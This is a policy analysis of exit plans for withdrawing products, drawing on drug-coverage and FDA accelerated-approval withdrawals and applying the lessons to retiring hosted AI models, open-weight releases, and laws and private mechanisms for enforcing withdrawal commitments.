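People can still use a product after the decision to withdraw it, so someone has to tell them, find them an alternative, and switch the product off or stop paying for it. An exit plan assigns these jobs before anybody depends on the product.

Take the hospital whose scheduling system turned out to put patients at risk. Before switching the system on, the hospital and its supplier could have agreed on these terms:

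- The supplier gives 90 days' notice, or none if patients are in danger.
- Staff check by hand any operations the system has already scheduled.
- The hospital keeps its old software in working order.
- The supplier pays for the move.
- The medical director tells staff and patients what is happening and why.
- The system can return if it passes the review it failed.

None of these items is hard to write down at the start. After a bad review, the customer has to bargain for each one, and the supplier has little reason to be generous to a customer it is losing.

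The substitute is probably the easiest item to get wrong. *Considering patient perspectives in economic evaluations of health interventions* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) argues that payers should define a grace period in which patients move to another treatment, and describes a case in which payers overlooked the consequences. In 2017 an advisory committee in Ontario recommended that the province stop funding heart monitors that record only when the patient starts them. Ontario now pays for such a monitor only if a cardiologist operates it, and also funds a more advanced device. Cardiologists objected that doctors had used the two devices for different kinds of patients, and there were too few cardiologists to supervise the testing.

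France ended public coverage of certain cough medicines in 2006, so patients had to pay for them, and prices rose by up to 200 per cent. In Italy, hospital admissions for a vein disease increased after payers stopped covering a group of drugs for it, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the loss of coverage caused the increase.

### An exit clause for every patient

England's first managed access agreement for a very rare disease had an unusually blunt exit clause. The drug, elosulfase alfa, treats mucopolysaccharidosis type 4A, an inherited condition that damages the bones, joints, heart and lungs. NICE recommended it conditionally in December 2015, for five years. Under the clause, if NICE did not recommend the drug at the end of that period, NHS funding would stop for all patients, including those already taking it. The manufacturer, BioMarin, would work with NHS England to end treatment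 in a controlled way.

Stevens, Kenny and colleagues (2021) report in *Elosulfase alfa in the treatment of mucopolysaccharidosis type IVA* that patients learned of this before they joined. The team came from the patients' society, its research partner and BioMarin, all of which had reasons to want the drug to stay available. Of 89 eligible patients in England, 72 received it under the agreement.

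The agreement also contained stopping rules for individuals. A patient would lose access to the drug for missing more than three infusions in 14 months, failing to tolerate the infusions, or falling short of set results in regular assessments. Children under five were exempt, and patients could appeal if they thought an assessment had been done incorrectly. Patients who stopped were less likely to come back for check-ups, so researchers had trouble finding out what happened to them.

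The five years ended in December 2020, but the parties extended the period twice to give BioMarin more time for its submission. In November 2021 NICE's committee published a draft refusal, *Elosulfase alfa for treating mucopolysaccharidosis type 4A (review of HST2)* (2021). The committee accepted that the drug worked but found its cost far above the acceptable range.

The draft did not follow the exit clause. The committee wrote that its refusal was "not intended to affect treatment" that had already begun in the NHS. BioMarin and NHS England were to discuss those patients separately. A term fixed in 2015 was therefore open to negotiation by the time it might have applied. By late 2019 the patients had been on the drug for about four years on average, and no other treatment slowed the disease.

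We don't know how those talks would have ended, because the committee changed its mind. NICE's final guidance, *Elosulfase alfa for treating mucopolysaccharidosis type 4A (review of HST2)* (2022), recommended the drug for people of all ages. After the draft, BioMarin had revised its calculations to reflect the younger, healthier children who would start treatment in future, and the committee concluded that the cost was now within the acceptable range. BioMarin gives the NHS a confidential discount, so outsiders can't tell whether a lower price also helped. The committee still criticised the company's analysis and said it was disappointed, given the burden that data collection had placed on patients and staff.

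The warning at the start was worth giving because it let patients decide whether to begin a treatment they might lose, and nobody could later say that NHS England had hidden the possibility. But it did not give them anything to switch to, and an exit clause is probably hardest to carry out when there is no substitute.

### The Dutch disinvestment plan

All parties in the Dutch programme begun in 2019 sign an agreement that includes an exit strategy. Versteeg and colleagues report that it also covers the research, how patients will be informed and a disinvestment plan for ending payment. The parties also discuss possible later changes, such as a new drug for the same disease, and how these would affect coverage.

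The best feature of this arrangement is its timing, because everyone wants something when they sign. The company wants sales, and doctors and patients want the drug. Coverage is also "only in research", so there is a record of everyone who would need to be told about a withdrawal. Annual checks on progress and interim results can end a scheme early.

In the two exits where patients were still taking the drug, the payer had no choice about ending coverage, so those exits tested at most the practical side of these plans.

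### When US states stopped paying for weight-loss drugs

Payers can end access very quickly if they are willing to. Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, lets each state decide whether to cover weight-loss drugs. On 1 January 2026, California, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and South Carolina stopped covering the newest of these, GLP-1 receptor agonists such as Wegovy and Zepbound, for obesity. North Carolina had suspended its coverage for ten weeks in late 2025. These states were responding to budget pressure, not carrying out earlier commitments to withdraw coverage.

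*Medicaid Coverage Withdrawal and Dispensing of Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for Obesity* (Nyambod, Msemakweli and Onesphore, 2026) compared the five states that ended coverage with 12 that kept it. Medicaid-paid prescriptions fell by about 85 per cent within one quarter (uncertainty range 65 to 93 per cent). In the four states that stopped in January, the number fell from about 661,000 to 135,000. Some prescriptions continued because states must still cover some of these drugs for heart disease and sleep apnoea, and some states made exceptions for people under 21.

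Few people seem to have switched to other drugs that Medicaid paid for. Prescriptions for older weight-loss drugs rose only slightly. The same GLP-1 drugs are sold under other names for diabetes, and the researchers detected no significant change in those prescriptions.

Narrower criteria had a smaller effect. Virginia tightened its rules in 2023 and again in 2024, and prescriptions per person enrolled fell by 37 and then 23 per cent. Michigan limited coverage to people with morbid obesity in January 2026 but honoured existing authorisations for up to six months, and its prescriptions fell by 24 per cent. The data end in March, when many of those authorisations would still have been valid, so the full effect may have been larger. Because Michigan introduced the limit and the grace period together, it is impossible to say how much the grace period helped.

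The data are counts of prescriptions, so they cannot show how many patients stopped treatment, how many would-be patients never started, or how many paid for the drugs themselves. They also don't cover health, although people often regain weight after stopping. As with elosulfase alfa, researchers know least about the people who lost access. An exit plan could include funding to follow them for a year.

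North Carolina's experience suggests that restoring access doesn't quickly undo a withdrawal. The state announced on 5 September 2025 that it would suspend coverage, less than four weeks before the suspension began, and restored coverage on 12 December with the old criteria. Prescriptions per 1,000 people enrolled fell from 35.9 a quarter to 4.1, and recovered only to 20.1 in the next full quarter. That last figure was still provisional, so the recovery may have been somewhat better.

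### Steps short of withdrawal

A payer that doesn't want to stop paying altogether can narrow the group of patients, cut the price or pay only for patients who benefit. The Dutch tried paying only for patients who benefit with the asthma drug omalizumab. Makady and colleagues report that the manufacturer had to sign an agreement with every hospital that prescribed the drug, promising refunds that depended on patients' results. If the refunds did not arrive or a hospital would not cooperate, the institute would advise removing the drug.

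Paying for results can make a mediocre drug reasonable value. If a drug costs €12,000 a year and works for half of patients, the payer spends €24,000 for each patient it helps. With a full refund for the other half, the cost per patient helped falls to €12,000. But the patients who didn't benefit still had the side effects.

Makady and colleagues call the omalizumab scheme a success because it did start, and the ministry, hospitals and patients' organisations all took part. They also warn that following every conditional scheme with another of this kind would be burdensome.

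The case for such steps is that people will actually use them. An official who would never take a drug away from everyone may agree to limit it to the patients who benefit most. A narrower step also does less damage if the evidence turns out to be wrong. By this reasoning, if full withdrawal is the only action a commitment allows, officials will often not act at all.

The danger is that the payer takes a smaller step because it doesn't want to end coverage. When the Dutch institute kept the drugs for Pompe and Fabry disease, its conditions included negotiating the price, asking doctors whether they could lower the cost per patient, and creating a separate fund for rare diseases. These were sensible, but the institute did not say that coverage would end if nobody carried them out. The omalizumab condition was better because it specified who had to do what and what would follow if they didn't.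 But the threatened consequence was only advice from a body whose advice to remove two other drugs had no effect.

Growth in use can also cancel the effect of a restriction. Virginia's first restriction cut quarterly prescriptions from 4.8 to 3.0 per 1,000 people enrolled, but they had reached 9.1 by the time the state tightened the rules again a year later. If a restriction cuts use of a product by 37 per cent and use then grows by 5 per cent a month, use returns to its original level in less than ten months. Use of AI products can grow much faster than that.

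Graded steps toward withdrawal are worth having if each one comes with a target, a date and the next step already chosen. For instance, a developer might limit a model to verified businesses for 60 days, and shut it down on day 61 unless monthly misuse incidents have fallen below a stated number. The target should be a number of incidents rather than a percentage cut in the misuse rate, because a lower rate can still mean more harm if use is growing.

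### Withdrawing a hosted model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has more choices than a payer. It can change what the model does, and for whom, within hours.

| Step | Suits | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier model | A fault that came in with an update | Any fault the earlier model shares |
| Remove one capability | A danger tied to one tool or subject | The underlying ability, which users may still reach by tricking the model |
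| Limit by user or region | A danger that depends on who is using the model, or a legal order in one country | Stolen accounts and tools that disguise a user's location |
| Close to new users | Waste, mild harm or an orderly wind-down | Everything existing users do |
| Shut down | Severe danger that narrower steps cannot contain | Copies and products outside the developer's control |

Returning to an earlier model is the least disruptive step, but it requires an earlier model that is safe and ready to run. When developers retire a model in the ordinary way, they direct customers to a newer one. For example, when Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, about 13 months after releasing it under stricter protections, it recommended Claude Opus 4.8. A newer model may well share the flaw that prompted a safety withdrawal, or be more dangerous.

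Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires models to free capacity for new ones but has committed to keeping the retired models' weights. An old model can therefore be in storage with no servers to run it. A developer that plans to fall back on an old model should reserve the computing power to run it and test the switch every few months.

Removing a capability is easiest when it depends on a separate tool. A developer can cut off a model's internet access completely, but a filter that blocks questions about weapons will miss some of them. The developer can also suspend individual accounts, much as the elosulfase alfa agreement stopped treatment for individual patients. Suspending accounts works for misuse the developer can trace to a user, but not for a model that misbehaves on its own.

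Developers already close products to newcomers first, for commercial reasons. In May 2026 OpenAI stopped letting new organisations train their own versions of its models on its self-serve platform. In July it extended the block to organisations that hadn't used one of these versions in the past 60 days, and in January 2027 it will extend it to everyone else. Customers can keep using versions they have already trained until OpenAI retires the underlying model. Microsoft limits a model to existing customers 12 months after launch and schedules its retirement for month 18, and Google blocks new access one month before a model's retirement date. Closing to newcomers first reduces the number of people who will have to move, but it doesn't stop misuse by people who already have accounts.

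Another helpful technique is to interrupt a service briefly before closing it. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software, used this technique when it closed GitHub Models, a service for trying out and using AI models. GitHub (2026) announced that it would close the service to all customers on 30 July and scheduled short interruptions on 16 and 23 July, during which requests would fail. Customers can use such an interruption to find which of their products still depend on the service while there is time to fix them. A developer could run one soon after launch, when few people rely on the model, to learn how disruptive a real withdrawal would be.

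The commitment also has to specify which kinds of access end. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but let business and education customers keep using it in their customised chatbots until April. Software companies can use versions of it until 14 January 2027. OpenAI may also sell some customers dedicated capacity to run a model after its shutdown date. These exceptions are reasonable for an old product, but with the same exceptions a developer could announce that it had withdrawn a dangerous model while its largest customers kept using it.

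Other companies may also control some of the access to a model. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's cloud services offer Claude models under their own retirement schedules, so Anthropic's published dates don't apply there. To withdraw a model everywhere, a developer needs contracts that require such partners to stop serving it within a stated time.

The announcement may fail to reach some users for similar reasons. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own service, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the retirement dates themselves. Members of the public may not know that another company's app they use runs on the model. An exit plan can require each business customer to pass the notice on, and require the developer to explain the danger as fully as it can without helping anyone exploit it.

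### Notice and guarantees of service

Customers want long notice because it makes switching cheaper, but a dangerous model keeps doing harm during the notice period. Suppose switching costs users $90 million if the model disappears overnight and less if they have time to prepare. The table adds the harm done during the notice period, in millions of dollars.

| Notice | Switching cost | Total if harm is $1 million a day | Total if harm is $5 million a day |
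|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 30 days | 30 | 60 | 180 |
| 60 days | 15 | 75 | 315 |
| 180 days | 5 | 185 | 905 |

For the milder harm, 30 days is the best of these periods. Once the harm exceeds $2 million a day, the developer should give no notice. Notice also gives people who misuse the model a reason to hurry. If the danger comes from one capability, the developer can avoid much of this conflict by removing that capability immediately and giving ordinary notice for the rest.

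Developers' normal notice periods are much too long for an emergency. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised versions and perhaps two weeks for previews. It makes an exception if "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", and Microsoft reserves a similar right to an emergency retirement. (OpenAI doesn't always give six months in ordinary cases either: it announced the January shutdown of GPT-4o's remaining versions only three months ahead.)

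Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models and does not mention a safety exception alongside that promise. It also publishes the earliest date on which it expects to retire each model, which for Claude Fable 5.2 is 9 November 2027. It calls these dates tentative, but a business that has planned around one will probably treat it as a guarantee. A commitment to withdraw a dangerous model within, say, a week would conflict with the 60-day promise as it stands. The simplest remedy is to state a safety exception beside the promise, so that customers see both before they build on a model.

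If the safety exception to a notice period is too loose, a developer could use it to pass off a commercial decision as a safety withdrawal. Requiring the developer to publish the condition that triggered the withdrawal, and to refund customers for service they have paid for but not received, would make this less tempting. The refund should be automatic, because a developer that can dispute it will be slower to withdraw.

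The plan should also set the terms for bringing a model back. OpenAI (2026) said it restored GPT-4o in 2025 partly because some users needed more time to move their work to another model. That is a fair reason to reverse a product decision, but if the model had been unsafe, the same need would have been a reason to help users move faster. Anthropic hopes to make its past models publicly available again one day, and it would be sensible to exclude any model it had withdrawn as dangerous until that model passed the test it failed.

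### What nobody can recall

Everything described so far depends on the developer controlling the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and pass on copies. The developer can stop offering the download, but it cannot switch off existing copies.

In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later somebody posted the weights publicly, and they kept circulating despite Meta's takedown requests. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, and other users put copies back up. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99 per cent delete it when asked, 100 copies remain, and any one of them can supply everybody else. The people who ignore the request are also likely to include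 those the developer was most worried about.

Withdrawing a licence would still probably lead large companies to stop using the model, because of the legal and reputational risks. This might be enough for a model that gives bad medical advice through well-known apps, but it would do very little about one that helps criminals break into computers.

A hosted model's effects can also outlast its shutdown. A company may have trained a smaller model on its answers, and software the hosted model wrote will keep running, along with any security flaws. The developer can't undo this, but it can keep records so it can warn affected customers, as a car maker does when it discovers a faulty part.

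For a model with published weights, a promise to withdraw can mean little more than a promise to stop distributing it, so the condition has to apply before publication. A developer could offer the model only through its own servers for six months, let outsiders test it with the safeguards removed, and publish the weights only if it passes. If the results are inconclusive by then, the weights should stay unpublished, since the developer can still release them later.

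## Giving someone else the power to enforce the promise

A developer with a good exit plan can still decide not to use it. Drug regulators can end a product's approval over its maker's objections, a power that most bodies judging conditional promises lack. Dutch patients lost ataluren this way, after the European regulator ended its approval and the payer stopped covering it.

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions. To get this approval, a company only has to show that its drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. If the trial fails, or the company neglects it, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

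### Avastin for breast cancer

Avastin (bevacizumab) was already on sale for other cancers when the FDA gave it accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer on 22 February 2008. Karst (2011) explains in *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval* that the approval rested on a single trial. In that trial, the drug delayed the cancer's growth by a median of 5.5 months but was not shown to lengthen or improve patients' lives.

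Two confirmatory trials were already running. Their results reached the FDA in November 2009 and showed a smaller delay. An advisory committee voted 12 to 1 to remove the breast cancer use, and on 16 December 2010 the FDA proposed to withdraw it.

The manufacturer, Genentech, asked for a hearing, and the approval remained in force in the meantime, as FDA's *Avastin (bevacizumab) Information* (2010) told patients. After a two-day hearing in June 2011, the committee voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal, and the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, ended the approval on 18 November. She wrote that women taking the drug risked life-threatening side effects without proof of a benefit that would justify the risk. The withdrawal came two years after the bad results and 11 months after the proposal.

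Women with breast cancer could still get Avastin, because it stayed on the market for other cancers and American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for unapproved uses. The ASCO Post's *FDA Announces Bevacizumab Decision* reports that Medicare had no immediate plans to change its coverage. Two large private insurers planned to keep paying and another planned to stop. In Europe the drug kept its authorisation for breast cancer, but NICE declined to recommend it at a cost of more than £82,000 per QALY, according to *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* (Cherla, Naci and colleagues, 2021). A regulator's decision may therefore determine what a company can advertise, but not who gets the product.

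### Makena for preterm birth

On 3 February 2011 the FDA approved Makena, an injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The trial behind the approval found fewer births before 37 weeks. It was not designed to show whether the babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second trial to find out.

The second trial was nearly four times as large and found neither healthier babies nor fewer early births. The manufacturer announced the results in March 2019. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal on 5 October 2020. The manufacturer requested a hearing nine days later and was then bought by a company called Covis.

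Celia Witten, the FDA official who presided over that hearing, described the delays in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023). The agency took until August 2021 to grant the request. Preparations, including disputes over documents, took another 14 months, and the hearing lasted three days in October 2022. The FDA withdrew Makena and eight generic versions on 6 April 2023 (FDA, 2023), 30 months after the proposal and four years after the bad results.

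Covis accepted that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit, and the advisory committee agreed, 15 to 0. But the company argued that the drug might still work for women at higher risk, because most of the women in the second trial lived outside the United States and had a lower risk. The FDA's analysts checked the subgroups defined in advance and found no effect in any of them. Covis also offered a new analysis that seemed to favour the drug in women whose previous baby had come very early. The analysts did not get the same result when they applied it to a similar group in the first trial. The committee voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena to be effective.

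A company can usually find an argument like this after a failed trial, and it has good reason to pursue one if sales continue during the appeal. Suppose a drug earns $10 million a month and an appeal costs $20 million. A company certain to lose would still gain $280 million from a 30-month appeal, or $50 million from a seven-month one. It would gain nothing if an independent party held the earnings during the appeal and released them only if the company won.

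### What followed other failed trials

*Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials* (Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim, 2021) identified 18 cancer drug uses whose required trials had failed or, in two cases, never finished. By July 2021, manufacturers had voluntarily withdrawn 11 of them and the FDA had revoked approval for one, Avastin for breast cancer. The other six remained approved, two of them with full approval.

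Twelve withdrawals out of 18 is a much better record than the first Dutch scheme's none out of two. It also shows that the legal power works mostly by making refusal pointless. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that manufacturers have contested only three proposed withdrawals in the history of accelerated approval.

The power worked slowly, though, and for many years the FDA seldom used it. In Gyawali and colleagues' sample, the median delay between bad results and withdrawal was 1.6 years, and more than half of the voluntary withdrawals happened in 2021. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawals of cancer uses from 1999 to 2021 and 25 since. The law had barely changed when the increase began, so the FDA's willingness to press companies must explain part of the increase.

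The larger picture looks like this:

| Approvals counted | Total | Confirmed | Withdrawn | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer uses approved 1992 to 2022, status in August 2024 | 167 | 102 | 31 | 34 |
| All uses approved 1992 to 2024 | 344 | 189 | 45 | 110 |

The cancer figures come from Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues' *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (2025), and the wider count comes from Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*. Of the cancer uses with an outcome, 23 per cent were withdrawn, about twice the share in England's Cancer Drugs Fund, although the two programmes admit drugs on different evidence.

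Some of the remaining approvals were confirmed on weak evidence, because a regulator that can force a withdrawal can also decide that a failed trial was good enough. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) describes a study of 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017, of which 63 per cent gained full approval but only 43 per cent showed longer survival or better quality of life. Avastin itself gained full approval for a brain cancer after a trial in which it improved neither survival nor quality of life.

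Publishing bad results reduced the use of some cancer drugs even before their legal status changed. RAPS's *Study* reports on three drugs whose makers later withdrew them for five cancer uses. Doctors chose them for 35.5 per cent of new treatments before the negative trials appeared, and for 15.7 per cent between publication and withdrawal. Doctors can read a trial and prescribe something else, but people harmed by another person's use of an AI model cannot choose which model that person uses.

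### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the rules in December 2022, partly because of the dispute over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. By the date of approval, it must set conditions for the trial's progress, such as enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report about every six months instead of every year.

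Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to speed up withdrawal. Tibau and colleagues found that withdrawn cancer uses had stayed approved for a median of 3.8 years if the trial was running at approval and 7.3 years if it wasn't. Some of that difference may reflect slower handling of older drugs. But an early start also avoids the recruiting problem that weakened the Dutch studies.

The reform also replaced the old hearing. A company now gets notice, an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal. The public can comment. The company can ask for an advisory committee only if none has already advised on the matter. Draft guidance from the FDA says 30 days should generally be enough to appeal, but the law sets no deadline for the agency's decision.

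Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, was the first to go through this procedure. Its trial had failed and suggested that patients taking it died sooner. Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, trace the case from the proposal on 7 July 2023 to the final decision on 23 February 2024. The process took 231 days, 144 of them after the only meeting. The official who made the decision came from a different part of the agency from the one that had proposed withdrawal. He rejected the company's suggestion that Pepaxto stay on the market, perhaps for fewer patients, during further studies.

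Seven months is a large improvement on 30, but Pepaxto was an easy case. Its maker had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021, so it had little revenue to protect. An advisory committee had also already met. Nobody has tested the new procedure on a profitable drug whose maker wants to contest the withdrawal.

Unfinished trials also remain a problem. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 unconfirmed cancer drugs in the United States had passed the deadline for their trials. Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials, according to AJMC (2025). Europe's regulators have done fairly well at getting studies finished. *The Role of Regulator-Imposed Post-Approval Studies in Health Technology Assessments* (Vreman, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) reports that they required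 98 studies of 36 conditionally approved drugs, and that companies had completed 77 by the end of 2018. But only about one in six of the clinical trials used an outcome such as survival as its main measure.

Legal power therefore let regulators act on a failed study even when the company objected, which most payers could not do. But approval still continues by default until the FDA acts, and seven months is longer than many AI models remain their developer's newest. A law for AI would need a way to suspend access during a dispute. American drug law allows this for imminent hazards, but the government has apparently used that power only once, against the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

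### Laws that bind AI developers

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to make a developer withdraw a model. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models released before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or through experts it appoints. It can then request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover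 or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $50 billion a year, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

Outsiders can prompt an investigation. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. The developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

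The Act also lets the Commission make a developer's offer legally binding if the developer is under scrutiny and offers to take particular measures against a systemic risk. This would suit a withdrawal commitment well, because the developer could supply the technical detail and would no longer be free to drop the commitment.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can show that they comply. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and otherwise to take steps that can include withdrawing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Each signatory defines "acceptable" for itself, but must do so in a document that the Commission can examine.

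The Commission had apparently not ordered any withdrawal under these powers by early December 2026, four months after it gained them. An order would cover only the EU, so a developer could keep serving the same model elsewhere.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is less strict. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish safety information and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. They may change the framework, but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 does not let the state order a model off the market.

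An early dispute showed how hard it can be to enforce a company's own wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, according to *Fortune*. A court could disagree with OpenAI's interpretation of its own rule, but only if the attorney general sued, and no such suit appears to have followed.

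The fine is also tiny compared with a large AI company's revenue. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year, or $1 million in under two hours. The penalty might still matter if an official finding of violation drove away customers or helped injured people sue.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish and follow frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The governor negotiated changes that removed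 this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

### Private ways to bind a company

A company can give up some control without waiting for a law. Anthropic has gone further than most by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect a majority of its board. Trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, according to the company's filing to sell shares to the public, which *Fortune* reported on in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). So they would lose less than ordinary directors might if the company withdrew a profitable model.

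The trust can replace directors, but it can't withdraw a model itself. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the board seats the trust controls. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended. Public shareholders will have almost no control, which protects the board from investors who want to keep a dangerous model on sale. But it also means that only the founders and the trust can replace a board that breaks the company's promises. The reversal of Sam Altman's firing at OpenAI in 2023 suggests that formal authority may not be enough to enforce those promises.

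When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its board's safety committee could require safeguards, including halting a model's release. If OpenAI ignored the committee, the attorneys general could try to enforce the agreement. The agreement is clearest about stopping a release, so it may be less useful once a model has users.

Customer contracts are harder to change than a published policy because both sides have to consent. But a customer usually wants the product to keep working. A hospital might insist on withdrawal if a model endangers its own patients, but it has no particular reason to act when the model helps someone attack a power station. Government buyers have a wider interest in public safety, so they could make a withdrawal clause a condition of purchase and let a named public body enforce it.

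Outside auditors can see evidence that the public can't. They usually respond to problems with an unfavourable report, which has little effect if the developer can keep it confidential or hire someone else next year. An auditor's finding has more effect if another document attaches a consequence to it. For example, a lender, insurer or large customer could require a clean report every six months and specify that access to the model ends if none arrives.

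The most direct private penalty is money that the developer hands over in advance and loses if it breaks its promise. Similarly, US federal law requires coal companies to guarantee the cost of restoring land before they mine it. Some states accepted little more than a promise from large companies, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with huge restoration costs outstanding. An AI developer's deposit should therefore be real money held in an independent account.

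A deposit can be smaller than a fine because its loss is more certain. An $80 million deposit that a developer is sure to lose if it breaks its promise deters it as much as a one-in-five chance of a $400 million fine. The deposit would have to grow with revenue, for the same reason that a fine would. The arbiter would have to earn the same fee whatever the decision, and the forfeited money would have to go to a recipient with no part in that decision, such as a research charity. No frontier developer appears to have posted such a deposit.

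| Arrangement | Who can start the process | Who sees the evidence | Who can overrule | Cost of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA accelerated approval | FDA | FDA, which receives the trial data | Commissioner, then courts | Loss of approval |
| EU AI Act | Commission, prompted by scientists or business users | Commission and its experts | EU courts | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | State officials, partly; the public sees published reports | Courts | Up to $1 million per violation |
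| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | State officials | New state office | Courts | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees, through the board | Board and trustees | Those able to amend the trust | Directors may lose their seats |
| Customer contract | Customer | Whoever the contract names | Court or arbitrator | Damages or lost business |
| Outside auditor | Auditor, if given access | Auditor | Usually the developer | Bad publicity, unless tied to another penalty |
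| Deposit | Anyone the agreement names | Independent arbiter | Court, on limited grounds | The deposit |

Only the first two rows include a public body that can demand the product's removal. The private arrangements work best together. For example, an auditor's finding could trigger the release of the deposit.

### Agreements between rivals

Each of these arrangements binds one company, which may lose customers to rivals that made no promise. Suppose withdrawing a model alone would cost a developer $200 million, including $150 million in business lost to competitors. If its competitors withdrew similar models at the same time, it would lose only the other $50 million. A developer that expected $120 million in penalties and liability for keeping its model deployed would therefore withdraw it if its rivals did the same, but not alone.

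On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company could pass one only after showing adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The proposed measure was perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

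Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks. A developer could use it to make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. This is a strong objection to measuring capability by perplexity, but rivals could instead agree on a set of dangerous tasks and have one outside body test everybody's models.

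Such an agreement could be illegal in the United States, where deals between rivals to limit what they sell are highly suspect under competition law. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an unlawful agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

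Companies can't assume that a good motive will protect them from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept the public safe. Joint promises also aren't always good for safety. In 1969 the US government accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case without admitting guilt. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators.

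It would probably be safest for a government to set the condition and apply it to every developer, since companies that obey a law are not making a private deal. Failing that, each developer could separately promise to act on the same independent evaluator's findings. This carries less legal risk than a joint promise, although a court might still ask whether the companies had arranged it among themselves.

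### The case against outside enforcement

A regulator can withdraw something that works. The leukaemia drug gemtuzumab left the US market after a failed trial, and the FDA later reapproved it at a lower dose. The lung cancer drug gefitinib returned for patients whose tumours have a particular mutation. Some patients who could have benefited presumably went without them in the meantime.

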